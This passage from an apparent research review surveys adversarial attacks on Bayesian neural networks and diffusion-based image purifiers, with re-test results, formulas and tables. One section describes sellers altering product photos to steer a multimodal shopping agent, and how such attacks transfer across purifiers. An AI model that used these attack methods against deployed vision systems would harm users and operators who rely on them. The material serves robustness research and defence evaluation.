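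One error was applying softmax twice. Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so it has already applied softmax, but standard attack software expects raw scores and applies it again. With ten classes, the correct digit then appears to have a probability of 23% instead of 100% when the network is certain of it, and 8.5% instead of zero when the network is certain of a wrong digit. The loss that the attacker is trying to raise can therefore range only from 1.46 to 2.46 instead of from zero to infinity, which weakens the attack.

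The code also averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Let $p_s$ be the probability that network $s$ gives to the correct label, and $L_s = -\ln p_s$ its loss. The correct gradient is

$$\nabla_x\Big[-\ln \frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s\Big] = \sum_s \frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\, \nabla_x L_s.$$

This gives most weight to the networks that the attack has not yet fooled. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.01, the first gets 99% of the weight. The plain average weights them equally, so the attacker keeps trying to fool a network that is already wrong.

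The remaining error was numerical. These networks produced very large scores before the softmax. When the top score exceeds all the others by more than about 104, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to exactly zero. The gradient then also becomes zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow, for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting pictures on the original network.

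The comparison in the table is not quite fair, because the re-test used a budget of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST but three times the original. Some of the fall must come from the larger budget. However, Feng and colleagues also attacked their own networks at a range of smaller budgets. The results varied a good deal with the training settings, but they found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks there either.

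At the standard budgets, their own networks did no better than the re-tested ones. The table shows accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. Function-space variational inference is a newer method that fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of over its weights.

| Method | MNIST, budget 0.3 | FashionMNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
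|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.57% | 6.73% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Variational inference | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

The attacker drew only 10 sets of weights per step, while the defence averaged over 100. The main gap in the evidence is that Feng and colleagues could run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only on a network with 100,000 weights, so larger networks with a nearly exact posterior might behave differently.

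The results are very different under a weak attack. With a single gradient step, the function-space network kept 43.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary network 23.95%. From this result alone, a researcher would conclude that the Bayesian method helped. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024), which presents a way to build Bayesian networks with fewer computational resources, reports better resistance to attack on CIFAR-10 but uses only this single-step attack.

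### Rejecting uncertain inputs

When a Bayesian neural network gives the wrong label, its prediction might still be uncertain. This uncertainty is usually measured by the entropy of the average prediction, which is zero when all the probability is on one label and largest when it is spread evenly. Part of this entropy comes from uncertainty within each of the networks being averaged, and the rest comes from disagreement between them. If two networks each put all their probability on a different label, the average is 50/50 and all the uncertainty is disagreement. If both predict 50/50 for those labels, the average is the same but there is no disagreement. Disagreement should be the better sign of an unfamiliar input.

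Feng and colleagues tested rejection on an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures. The detector rejects the most uncertain inputs first, and the score is the accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network labels every clean picture correctly and every attacked one wrongly, a perfect detector scores about 85%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean pictures first scores about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give the extremes as 87.5% and 12.5%, which assumes that accuracy changes in a straight line.)

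Their strongest attack, PGD+, takes 40 steps to make the predicted label wrong, then 40 more to lower the uncertainty, within the same budget. On MNIST, the score under PGD+ was 60% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 27% with dropout, 20% with variational inference and 18% with the function-space method. The three methods they could run on CIFAR-10 all scored about 20%. The nearly exact posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo therefore helped somewhat on MNIST, but it scored only 41% on FashionMNIST.

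Plain PGD pushed most of the scores below 50%, even though it does not account for uncertainty. It keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. The network then appears more certain about the attacked pictures than about many clean ones.

These results contradict the findings of Smith and Gal (2018), whose well-known detector used dropout to flag attacked pictures of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found a double softmax in that work too, along with two errors in how groups of pictures were compared. The software processed clean, attacked and noisy pictures in separate batches and adjusted the network to each batch, so the detector could pick up differences between the batches. It also capped the noisy pictures' brightness at 1 on a scale that went up to 255, which made them nearly identical to each other. After the corrections,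 the detector did no better than rejecting pictures at random. A stronger attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

An attacker can also make the detector reject normal inputs. Feng and colleagues altered photographs of house numbers, which a CIFAR-10 classifier ought to reject, to lower the classifier's uncertainty. The detector then accepted the house numbers and rejected the normal CIFAR-10 pictures first, and its score fell to about 15%, the lowest possible.

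### Choosing the whole prediction

Arce and colleagues describe more general attacks of this kind in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. The attacker picks any average over the network's predictions, $\mu(x')$, and a target value $G^*$ for it, then minimises $\lVert \mu(x') - G^* \rVert^2$. The gradient is $2(\mu(x') - G^*)^\top \nabla \mu(x')$, and the attacker has to estimate both factors from random draws. Using the same draws for both would bias the product, so the attack uses separate draws for each.

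The attacker can also specify a target distribution over all possible answers and minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the network's prediction. The gradient then contains a ratio of two averages, and plain sampling gives a biased estimate of this ratio. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by randomly combining estimates that use different numbers of samples.

They tried both attacks on a small Bayesian network that classifies MNIST digits, using letters as the unfamiliar inputs. Before the attack, the network was much more uncertain about letters than about digits. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 made it so uncertain about digits that its uncertainty was nearly useless for telling them from letters. Making it confident about letters was harder, but a change of the same size almost eliminated the difference in uncertainty between letters and digits.

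In another example, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency that predicts quality with a Bayesian network. The winery wants the agency to predict twice the average quality with four times the variance. Changing the measurements by 0.7 in $\ell_2$ norm raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9.

Keeping the network secret may not help much. When the winery tried only to raise the expected price, an attack computed on a network of a different design, trained on the same data, was almost as effective as a white-box attack. An attacker with a third of the data was less effective but still changed the prediction substantially. These networks are tiny (the wine model has three hidden neurons), so the experiments mainly demonstrate the attack method.

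### What defenders have kept

Bortolussi and colleagues also report new experiments, but they completed them before the re-test appeared, so the results don't address it. With a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy under PGD was 86.4% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. The Bayesian networks are still more accurate, but by a smaller margin than in the 2020 figures. Their attack formula again averages gradients across networks, and they ran PGD for only 15 steps, so a better attack would probably lower the Bayesian networks' accuracy further.

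They also found Bayesian networks more robust to ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients because it estimates them by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. This avoids some coding errors, but if the output is flat around the input, ZOO's estimate is no more useful than the gradient PGD computes.

A guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack would be more convincing. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021) provide one by calculating the range of outputs that changes within the budget can produce. Suppose a neuron computes $2u - v$, with $u$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $v$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives, for each sampled network, the lowest possible probability of the correct label and the highest possible probability of each other label.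 If the correct label's lowest probability, averaged over the sampled networks, exceeds the averaged highest probability of every other label, no attack within the budget can change the answer.

Wicker and colleagues first trained ordinary Bayesian networks on MNIST, which had a certified accuracy of 0%. The ranges were too wide to prove anything, so this result doesn't show that every input was vulnerable. They then replaced the usual probability of the correct label in training with a mixture of 25% that probability and 75% the lowest possible one. This raised certified accuracy to about 75% on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, and about 50% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the standard one.

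Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in this paper's attack code as well. On FashionMNIST, these errors had raised the measured accuracy of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo under attack from about 6% to 40%. The certificates are unaffected because they don't use that code, but they come from a form of adversarial training. Feng and colleagues point out that this modified training no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. The guarantee also applies to one fixed set of sampled networks. If the defence draws new weights for every prediction, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

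*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives a robust posterior for linear regression by building the attack into the loss and then applying a generalised form of Bayes' rule. This is easy in linear regression because the worst error under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ has an exact formula, $|y - \theta \cdot x| + \varepsilon \lVert\theta\rVert_2$. In the paper's experiments, the robust posterior consistently withstood attacks better than the ordinary one. The paper also proves bounds on the expected loss for new data, with and without an attack. The worst-case loss for neural networks has no such formula, and most of the paper's analysis does not extend to them.

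## Cleaning images with generative models

Purification changes the picture before a single network classifies it, rather than averaging over many networks. Most purifiers use a generative model, which learns from normal pictures to produce new ones like them. If the model could produce only natural pictures with obvious labels, replacing the received picture with a similar one from the model would remove the attack.

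### Defense-GAN and PixelDefend

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa's Defense-GAN (2018) uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator $G$ turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. Training pits the generator against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. When a picture $x'$ arrives, Defense-GAN looks for the closest picture that the generator can produce:

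$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x' \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{x} = G(z^*).$$

It searches by gradient descent from several random starting points and passes the best result to the classifier, which never receives $x'$ itself.

Song and colleagues' PixelDefend (2018) uses a model that predicts each colour value of a picture from the values that precede it in reading order. PixelDefend goes through the received picture in that order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. The resulting picture is close to the received one but more probable under the model.

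Both were among the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018. PixelDefend makes thousands of abrupt choices in a row, so it has no useful gradient, but BPDA works around that. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) lists PixelDefend's CIFAR-10 accuracy as 95% on clean images and 9% under attack at the usual budget.

Defense-GAN held up better, though not for the intended reason. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs, which still look like the original digit but which the classifier mislabels. A perfect search of the generator's outputs would return such a picture unchanged, but the real search alters it slightly, which can be enough to spoil the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of digits. Defense-GAN also didn't work well on CIFAR-10, because the GAN couldn't reproduce those pictures accurately enough.

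### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model normally generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) starts partway through that process, from the input picture with noise added.

1. Add Gaussian noise to $x'$ up to a chosen noise level $t^*$.
2. Run the denoiser back from $t^*$ to zero.
3. Give the result to the unchanged classifier.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, write the noising step as

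$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The number $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 at $t=0$, where the picture is intact, to nearly 0 at $t=1$, where only noise is left. Going back, the network estimates the noise in the current picture, $z_\theta(x_t, t)$, and the denoiser subtracts a small part of it. In the standard version, it then adds a little fresh noise:

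$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\, z_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\; z.$$

Here $t$ counts discrete steps, $\alpha_t$ is the value of $\alpha$ at step $t$, and $\beta_t$ sets how much noise that step adds or removes. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 of the model's 1,000 steps, so $t^*$ is 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 255-step brightness scale, where the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8.

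Choosing $t^*$ involves a trade-off, because too little noise leaves the attack effective, while too much forces the denoiser to generate most of the image itself, which may turn a horse into a deer. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *ADBM* that clean accuracy fell and robust accuracy rose steadily as they increased the noise.

No practical noise level hides the attack completely. Noise with a standard deviation of 43 brightness steps is much larger than a change of 8 steps in any single value, but the attacker changes 3,072 values together. If each value moves by 8/255, the change has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.17 along any one direction. The noisy attacked picture is therefore about ten standard deviations from where the noisy clean one would be, and someone who knew the direction of the attack could tell the two apart almost every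 time. Reducing the gap to one standard deviation would take noise larger than the whole brightness scale, so DiffPure has to depend on the denoiser being insensitive to what is left of the attack.

### Why it was appealing

DiffPure doesn't require the defender to retrain the classifier or store training images. The defender can use an image diffusion model trained by someone else, and doesn't have to specify which type of attack to expect. Adversarial training, by comparison, tends to protect best against the type of attack used in training.

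An attack model is still implicit in the method, however. Leaving aside the extra noise in the first step, Kassis and colleagues give the probability that an ideal denoiser returns a particular picture $\hat{x}$ as

$$p(\hat{x} \mid x') \propto p(\hat{x})\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\lVert \hat{x}-x'\rVert_2^2}{2\,(1-\alpha(t^*))}\right).$$

Cleaning an image with the denoiser applies Bayes' rule from the averaging identity, with the attack modelled as Gaussian noise, so each cleaning roughly samples one of the possible original images. But a real attacker chooses the change deliberately and can pick one that the denoiser handles badly.

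Cleaning also takes time. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds to clean a single ImageNet photograph with DiffPure on one high-end graphics processor. Taking fewer denoising steps is faster. Li and colleagues tried a sampler that adds no noise during denoising, and found that one large step gave 41.41% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as 100 small ones. The standard sampler with 100 steps gave 45.83%.

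### Four years of re-tests

Nie and colleagues reported 71.29% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, which was comparable to adversarial training at the time. The table shows how that result changed in later tests, which used between 256 and 512 images and did not all use the same classifier.

| Test | Condition for counting a picture as correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
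| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | One cleaning gives the right label | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | One cleaning gives the right label | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | One cleaning gives the right label | 45.83% |
| DiffHammer, 2024 | All ten cleanings give the right label | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All ten cleanings give the right label | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | The majority label of ten cleanings is right | 39.45% |
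| MEFA, 2026 | The combined prediction of 50 cleanings is right | 42.75% |

Better gradients explain the fall from 71% to about 45%. To attack DiffPure properly, an attacker has to trace the effect of each input value through every denoising step, and ordinary software does this by keeping all the intermediate results in memory. Nie and colleagues approximated the gradient to save memory. Lee and Kim used a different approximation, with fewer and longer denoising steps during the attack. Li and colleagues computed the exact gradient by saving only the intermediate images and recalculating the rest when needed. They averaged over 20 random draws at each of 200 attack steps, and doubling either number made no real difference.

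Recalculation can also go wrong, and Kassis and colleagues found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. In some, rounding made the denoiser run at slightly different noise levels the second time. Some didn't reproduce the same random noise, and others averaged over too few draws. All these mistakes weaken the attack. Even when they judged attacks by a single cleaning, as earlier tests had, Kassis and colleagues' corrected gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier test.

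The crudest approximation, which treats cleaning as changing nothing, is the most misleading. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) used it in a BPDA attack on DiffPure in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy over 50 cleanings, about twice what it kept under their exact-gradient attack. BPDA is therefore a poor test of diffusion purifiers, even though it broke PixelDefend.

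### Counting failures when the defence is random

The remaining differences in the table come mostly from how each test handles randomness. DiffPure draws new noise every time, so the same attacked picture may get the right label after one cleaning and the wrong one after the next. Suppose each cleaning has a 70% chance of giving the right label. A test that cleans the picture once would count it as correct 70% of the time. A test that cleans it ten times would count it as correct 3% of the time if all ten cleanings must succeed, and 85% of the time if at least six must.

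In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that testing one cleaning underestimates the risk from attackers who can resubmit a picture. A spammer, for example, can resend a blocked message and needs to succeed only once. Kassis and colleagues adopted the same strict test, but also proposed a better way to run the defence, which is to clean the picture several times and take a majority vote. Voting helps with pictures that are classified correctly after most cleanings, and makes the remaining failures more consistent. It raised DiffPure's accuracy from 17.19% to 39.45%.

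Du and colleagues argue that stopping an attack at the first failed cleaning exaggerates its success. In the strict test, the attacker checks ten cleanings after every step, for up to 100 steps. If each cleaning had only a 0.5% chance of failing, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the 1,000 failed. Du and colleagues therefore save the final attacked picture and clean it again 50 times. When they did this with pictures from an earlier attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% reported in the original paper.

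Both sides have a point, because the strict test suits a system that allows unlimited attempts, while the combined prediction suits one that always cleans an image many times before answering. For the second kind of system, careful re-tests roughly agree that DiffPure keeps about 40% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the best adversarially trained networks.

DiffHammer also chose the attack direction in a new way, on the theory that averaging gradients over all cleanings mixes useful ones with misleading ones. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented this method with their corrected gradients. Under the majority vote, it did better than the ordinary attack on only three pictures out of 256, and it did clearly worse against another purifier. Correct gradients seem to matter more to the attack's success than a new way of choosing its direction.

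### Guiding the denoiser with the received picture

Guided purification, introduced in 2022, pulls each denoising step towards the input image to preserve more of it. This allows more noise to be added without losing the subject, but the input may contain the attack. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a strong pull can make the denoiser rebuild the attack. In tests by Kassis and colleagues, guided purification kept 16.8% accuracy under a majority vote, less than half of DiffPure's figure.

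MimicDiffusion generates the cleaned picture from pure noise and uses the received picture only for guidance. Its original tests gave a robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10, far above any adversarially trained network. But the input could affect the classifier only through the guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so tracing its effect requires the gradient of a gradient, which standard software leaves out unless the tester specifically requests it. The attack therefore had almost no gradient information to use.

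With this path restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% accuracy under a majority vote of 128 cleanings. Accuracy was 2.73% when a single failed cleaning was enough to count a picture as an error.

### Smooth changes

An $\ell_\infty$ attack usually changes neighbouring pixels by unrelated amounts, so the changes look somewhat like the noise that a denoiser removes. Kassis and colleagues also tried low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across an area of the picture. A denoiser is less likely to remove these because natural pictures are full of gradual variation. The researchers limited the changes with LPIPS, which measures visual similarity using a neural network's features, and took the threshold from earlier research on changes that people don't notice.

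Against these changes, DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet, even with majority voting. This result isn't comparable with the 75% for adversarial training, because these changes can exceed 8/255. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did no better, at 0.78%. DiffPure therefore gave almost no protection against unfamiliar attacks here, although such protection was supposed to be purification's main advantage over adversarial training.

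### Why purification helps at all

An accuracy of 40% is still much better than the 0% of an undefended network. The original explanation was projection, in which noise drowns out the attack and the denoiser then returns the picture to the set of natural images. Kassis and colleagues object that this treats the denoiser as infallible. It is a neural network, and a gradient attack on the whole system can push it towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. They present this as a theorem in which the attack "optimizes" the denoiser's weights, but the weights don't change. The attacker changes the input, which alters the path that the denoising takes.

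Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, found that cleaning moved images farther from the originals in both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distance and made them less similar to the originals on a standard perceptual measure. This happened even when the researchers ran only the denoiser, without adding noise. As a group, however, the cleaned images became statistically more like clean images.

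These results rule out the idea that purification recovers the original picture. It could still work by a weaker version of projection, which produces any natural picture of the right class, since that is all a classifier needs. A different photograph of a horse would be much farther from the original than the attacked picture is, but would still be labelled "horse". Liu and Wei doubt that even this weaker version explains much, because the denoiser whose pictures were most natural as a group gave the least robustness.

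Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, argue that randomness is the main cause of this robustness. They gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence would use. One version of the purifier adds fresh noise at every denoising step, while another adds noise only at the start.

| Attacker's knowledge | Fresh noise at every step | Noise only at the start |
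|---|---|---|
| Not the random numbers | 47.27% | 42.19% |
| All the random numbers | 16.8% | 4.98% |

An attacker who knew only the starting noise could nearly defeat the second version, but the first version kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the later noise. So the initial noising, which is emphasised in the projection account, can't by itself account for most of the robustness.

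Randomness is a real obstacle to attackers as long as nobody can predict the noise. Li and colleagues found no gain from averaging over more than 20 draws, though more averaging would eventually reveal a usable gradient if the noise were merely hiding one. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the attacker has to compromise, because the best change to an image for one set of random numbers differs from the best change for another. Certified denoising, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image, can even turn the randomness into a guarantee of robustness. The figures in the bottom row, however, are for a defence whose random numbers have leaked.

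Liu and Wei found a third effect, a form of smoothing. They cleaned many slightly altered copies of one picture with the same random noise, and the copies' average $\ell_2$ distance from their centre fell from about 1.00 to 0.24. When the noise varied, the distance grew to 3.28. With the noise fixed, cleaning therefore shrinks small differences about fourfold, as if the attacker's budget had dropped from 8/255 to 2/255. The real benefit is smaller, because an attacker would look for the changes that shrink least.

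With the random numbers fixed, robust accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points, and it rose more with purifiers that compressed the differences more. The 23.7-point gain is higher than either figure in the bottom row of the table, but the two teams used different setups. The evidence suggests that smoothing gives modest protection and randomness adds much more.

A newer study, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), supports the part about smoothing. Wang and colleagues made small random changes to pictures and mapped which parts of the cleaned output responded, comparing diffusion purifiers with simple blurring and JPEG compression. Every method suppressed or smoothed the changes in some places but remained sensitive in others, and the sensitive places tended to be the same across methods. They suggest that this overlap is one reason an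 attack made on one purifier often works on others.

### Training the purifier on attacks

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that has only ever removed noise from normal pictures. ADBM, the method by Li and colleagues, retrains the model to start from a noisy *attacked* picture and finish at the clean original. If $\delta$ is the attacker's change, the training input at noise level $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;z + \frac{\alpha_{t^*}\,(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_{t^*})}\;\delta.$$

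The last term contains the whole attack at the noisiest level, $t^*$, and shrinks to zero as $t$ does, so the model learns to remove the attack gradually along with the noise. Training starts from an existing diffusion model and doesn't change the classifier, but it uses the classifier to generate the attacks.

Under the same strong attack at 8/255, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy and DiffPure 42.2%. The gain is small, and ADBM loses one of DiffPure's advantages because someone has to choose the attacks used in training. However, Li and colleagues report that ADBM is much more robust than adversarial training to types of attack that neither was trained on.

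Liu and colleagues also trained purifiers on attacks and tested whether the improvement depended on randomness. Against an attacker who knew the noise, accuracy rose from 4.98% to 39.16% for the purifier that adds noise only at the start, but only from 16.8% to 17.09% for the one that adds fresh noise at every step. So a purifier can learn to remove attacks without relying on secret random numbers, but the training doesn't work equally well for every design.

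### More noise, or none

NADD, by Nguyen and colleagues, adds far more noise than DiffPure and then steers the denoiser back towards the input image. It aims for a random point near that image, because aiming for the image itself would bring back the attack. The steering is strongest while the noise is high and stops before denoising ends. When Nguyen and colleagues continued steering to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero.

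NADD keeps 60.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD averaged over 20 draws, and 90.68% on clean images. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it keeps 44.23% under AutoAttack and takes about one second per image. The ImageNet figure is less convincing because the defence's randomness probably weakens AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored about 11 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test.

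With so much noise, most of the information about the subject has to come from the steering. This resembles MimicDiffusion's guidance, so a re-test should check that the attack's gradient passes through the steering. Nobody has yet published results for NADD with majority voting or repeated attempts. Even if its reported 60% is accurate, it is well below the best adversarially trained networks.

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) removes the randomness from purification, so an attacker has no random numbers to exploit. Like other optimisation-based purifiers, it searches near the received picture for one that a denoiser can reconstruct accurately after noise is added. Hoang and colleagues report 69.08% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack and 67.9% under a 200-step one, using a classifier that they had also trained on cleaned pictures.

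Those attacks used BPDA with the do-nothing stand-in, which failed badly against DiffPure. Du and colleagues give another example, a purifier that makes 1,500 small random moves towards more probable pictures. Earlier BPDA tests measured its accuracy at 54.90%, but a version with smoother internal functions kept only 6.08% under an exact-gradient attack. PurSAMERE also cleans in many steps, so its 69% accuracy could fall sharply in a similar test.

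### Pictures that AI agents act on

Purifiers may also help protect AI agents that look at a screen and decide what to do. An online seller could alter a product's photograph so that a shopping agent picks it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purification with an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes in both images and text. The agent chose among five products on a web page in one task and answered questions about text in photographs in another.

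Most diffusion purifiers first shrink the picture to the size that their diffusion model was trained on, often 256 by 256 pixels. This does little harm when a horse fills the frame, but it can make small text unreadable. On the photographs with text, one purifier lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points when it shrank the pictures, but by only 4.0 points when it cleaned them at full size in overlapping tiles.

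Part of that improvement came from voting. The 4.0-point figure is for a vote among 20 cleanings, while averaging the scores of four cleanings lost 10.8 points. Voting also multiplies the time taken. One cleaning of a photograph took 1.41 seconds with a fast version of the purifier and more than a minute with the original.

On the shopping pages, the attackers knew the agent's model but not the purifier. They could make visible changes of up to 64/255, designed to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply. With the purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of attacked pages. Simple alternatives that lowered accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did, such as mild JPEG compression, reached at most 40.0%. Stronger JPEG compression reached 68.3%, but it lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the purifier. The test had only 60 attacked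 pages, so the 85.0% could be off by about eight points either way.

Keeping the purifier secret may not protect an agent for long. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed attacks through one fast diffusion purifier and tried them on eight other purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression and several diffusion methods. With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker had the same classifier as the defender, but attackers would have a similar advantage against an agent built on an open model. They could compute attacks through any public purifier without knowing which one the agent uses.

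## Searching for the most likely original image

Instead of adding noise and removing it again, as DiffPure does, a purifier can search directly for the most probable original. The search uses the same two ingredients as the averaging identity, a model of normal inputs and an attack model, but the defender looks for a single best picture,

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x\; \big[\log p(x) + \log p(x' \mid x)\big]$$

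and passes $\hat{x}$ to the unchanged classifier. In the malware defence the second term came from a simulated attacker. Three image purifiers from 2023 to 2026 treat it in different ways, and comparing them gives some evidence on whether an attack model is worth having.

### Scoring a picture with a denoiser

Calculating $\log p(x)$ for a whole picture is difficult, but a diffusion model provides a good substitute. The defender adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the candidate picture, has the denoiser $D$ clean it, and measures how far the result is from the candidate:

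$$R(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\lVert D(x + \sigma\epsilon) - x\rVert_2^2\big].$$

The denoiser has learned to restore normal pictures, so this reconstruction error tends to be smaller for them than for attacked ones. Hoang and colleagues, whose purifier PurSAMERE searches in this way, show that for small $\sigma$ the error is approximately

$$R(x) \approx d + \sigma^2\big(\lVert s(x)\rVert_2^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla s(x)\big), \qquad s(x) = \nabla \log p(x),$$

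where $d$ is the number of values in the picture. The first term in the brackets is zero wherever the density is level, which includes valleys as well as peaks. The second is negative at a peak and positive in a valley. Lowering the error therefore tends to move the candidate towards a peak of $p(x)$.

### Score-Opt, which has no attack model

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) present a purifier called Score-Opt in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*. They had no information about $p(x' \mid x)$, so they tried three substitutes for it.

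The simplest method was to start the search at $x'$ and use only the reconstruction error. After enough steps, accuracy fell sharply on both clean and attacked pictures, because the pictures gradually lost their subjects. A peak of $p(x)$ need not look like a typical picture. For example, if 3,072 values each follow a standard normal distribution, the density is highest when all of them are zero, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away from that point. Without a second term, the search works only if the defender stops it early.

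Their next substitute was a penalty on the squared distance between $x$ and $x'$, which treats the attack as Gaussian noise. Under that assumption, the most probable attack is no change. Suppose PGD has moved every value by the full 8/255, and the defender assumes noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. The penalty then makes the true original less probable than the attacked image by a factor of $e^{1536}$, so $p(x)$ has to favour the original by more than that. In the experiments, the penalty preserved clean accuracy but lost a lot of robust accuracy, and the results depended heavily on its weight.

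The version that worked best compares the denoised images instead, penalising $\lVert D(x+\sigma\epsilon_1) - D(x'+\sigma\epsilon_2)\rVert_2^2$. Because the denoiser removes part of the attack from $x'$ before the comparison, the penalty pulls less strongly towards the attack. With this version, accuracy levelled off as the number of steps grew.

Under BPDA combined with EOT, Score-Opt kept 90.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A PGD attack with a better gradient reduced this to 67.68%. That attack ran the full defence to get the output, but computed the gradient as if the defence were a single denoising step. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks using this shortcut with attacks using the exact gradient, and found that both fooled the system on about 51% of images. However, they tested a version of Score-Opt that takes only one search step, so the result is weak evidence about the usual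 version, which takes several.

The gain also nearly disappeared when the classifier was already robust. An adversarially trained network scored 72.46% alone and 72.57% with Score-Opt. Against $\ell_2$ attacks, adding Score-Opt helped somewhat more, raising the score from 86.72% to 89.06%.

Score-Opt does not model the attack, which should at least help it against unfamiliar ones. It kept 93.36% accuracy against an attack that shifts parts of the picture slightly instead of changing their brightness, while the network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 3.13%. Score-Opt is also faster than step-by-step purification because it needs only about five steps instead of nearly 100, although each takes about twice as long as a denoising step.

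PurSAMERE uses a hard limit as its second term. It searches only within a fixed $\ell_2$ distance of $x'$, which assumes that every attack up to that size is equally likely. An $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.74, so a radius of 2 always includes the true original. Yet increasing the radius from 2 to 3 raised robust accuracy from 48.17% to 69.08%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.18% to 85.68%. If the search were recovering the original, the extra distance would not help. This fits Liu and Wei's finding that diffusion purifiers move images farther from their originals.

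### AAOpt, which learns from attacks

Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, replaced the missing term with a learned one. Their method, AAOpt, uses two diffusion models. One has learned from normal pictures, and the other from the changes that generated attacks made to pictures. The search minimises

$$-\log p(x) \;-\; \lambda \log p_{\text{pert}}(x - x').$$

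At each step, the first model provides a direction that makes the candidate look more natural. The defender also takes the difference between the candidate and the received picture, adds noise to it, and has the second model predict that noise. The prediction error provides a direction that makes the difference look more like a typical attack. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two directions.

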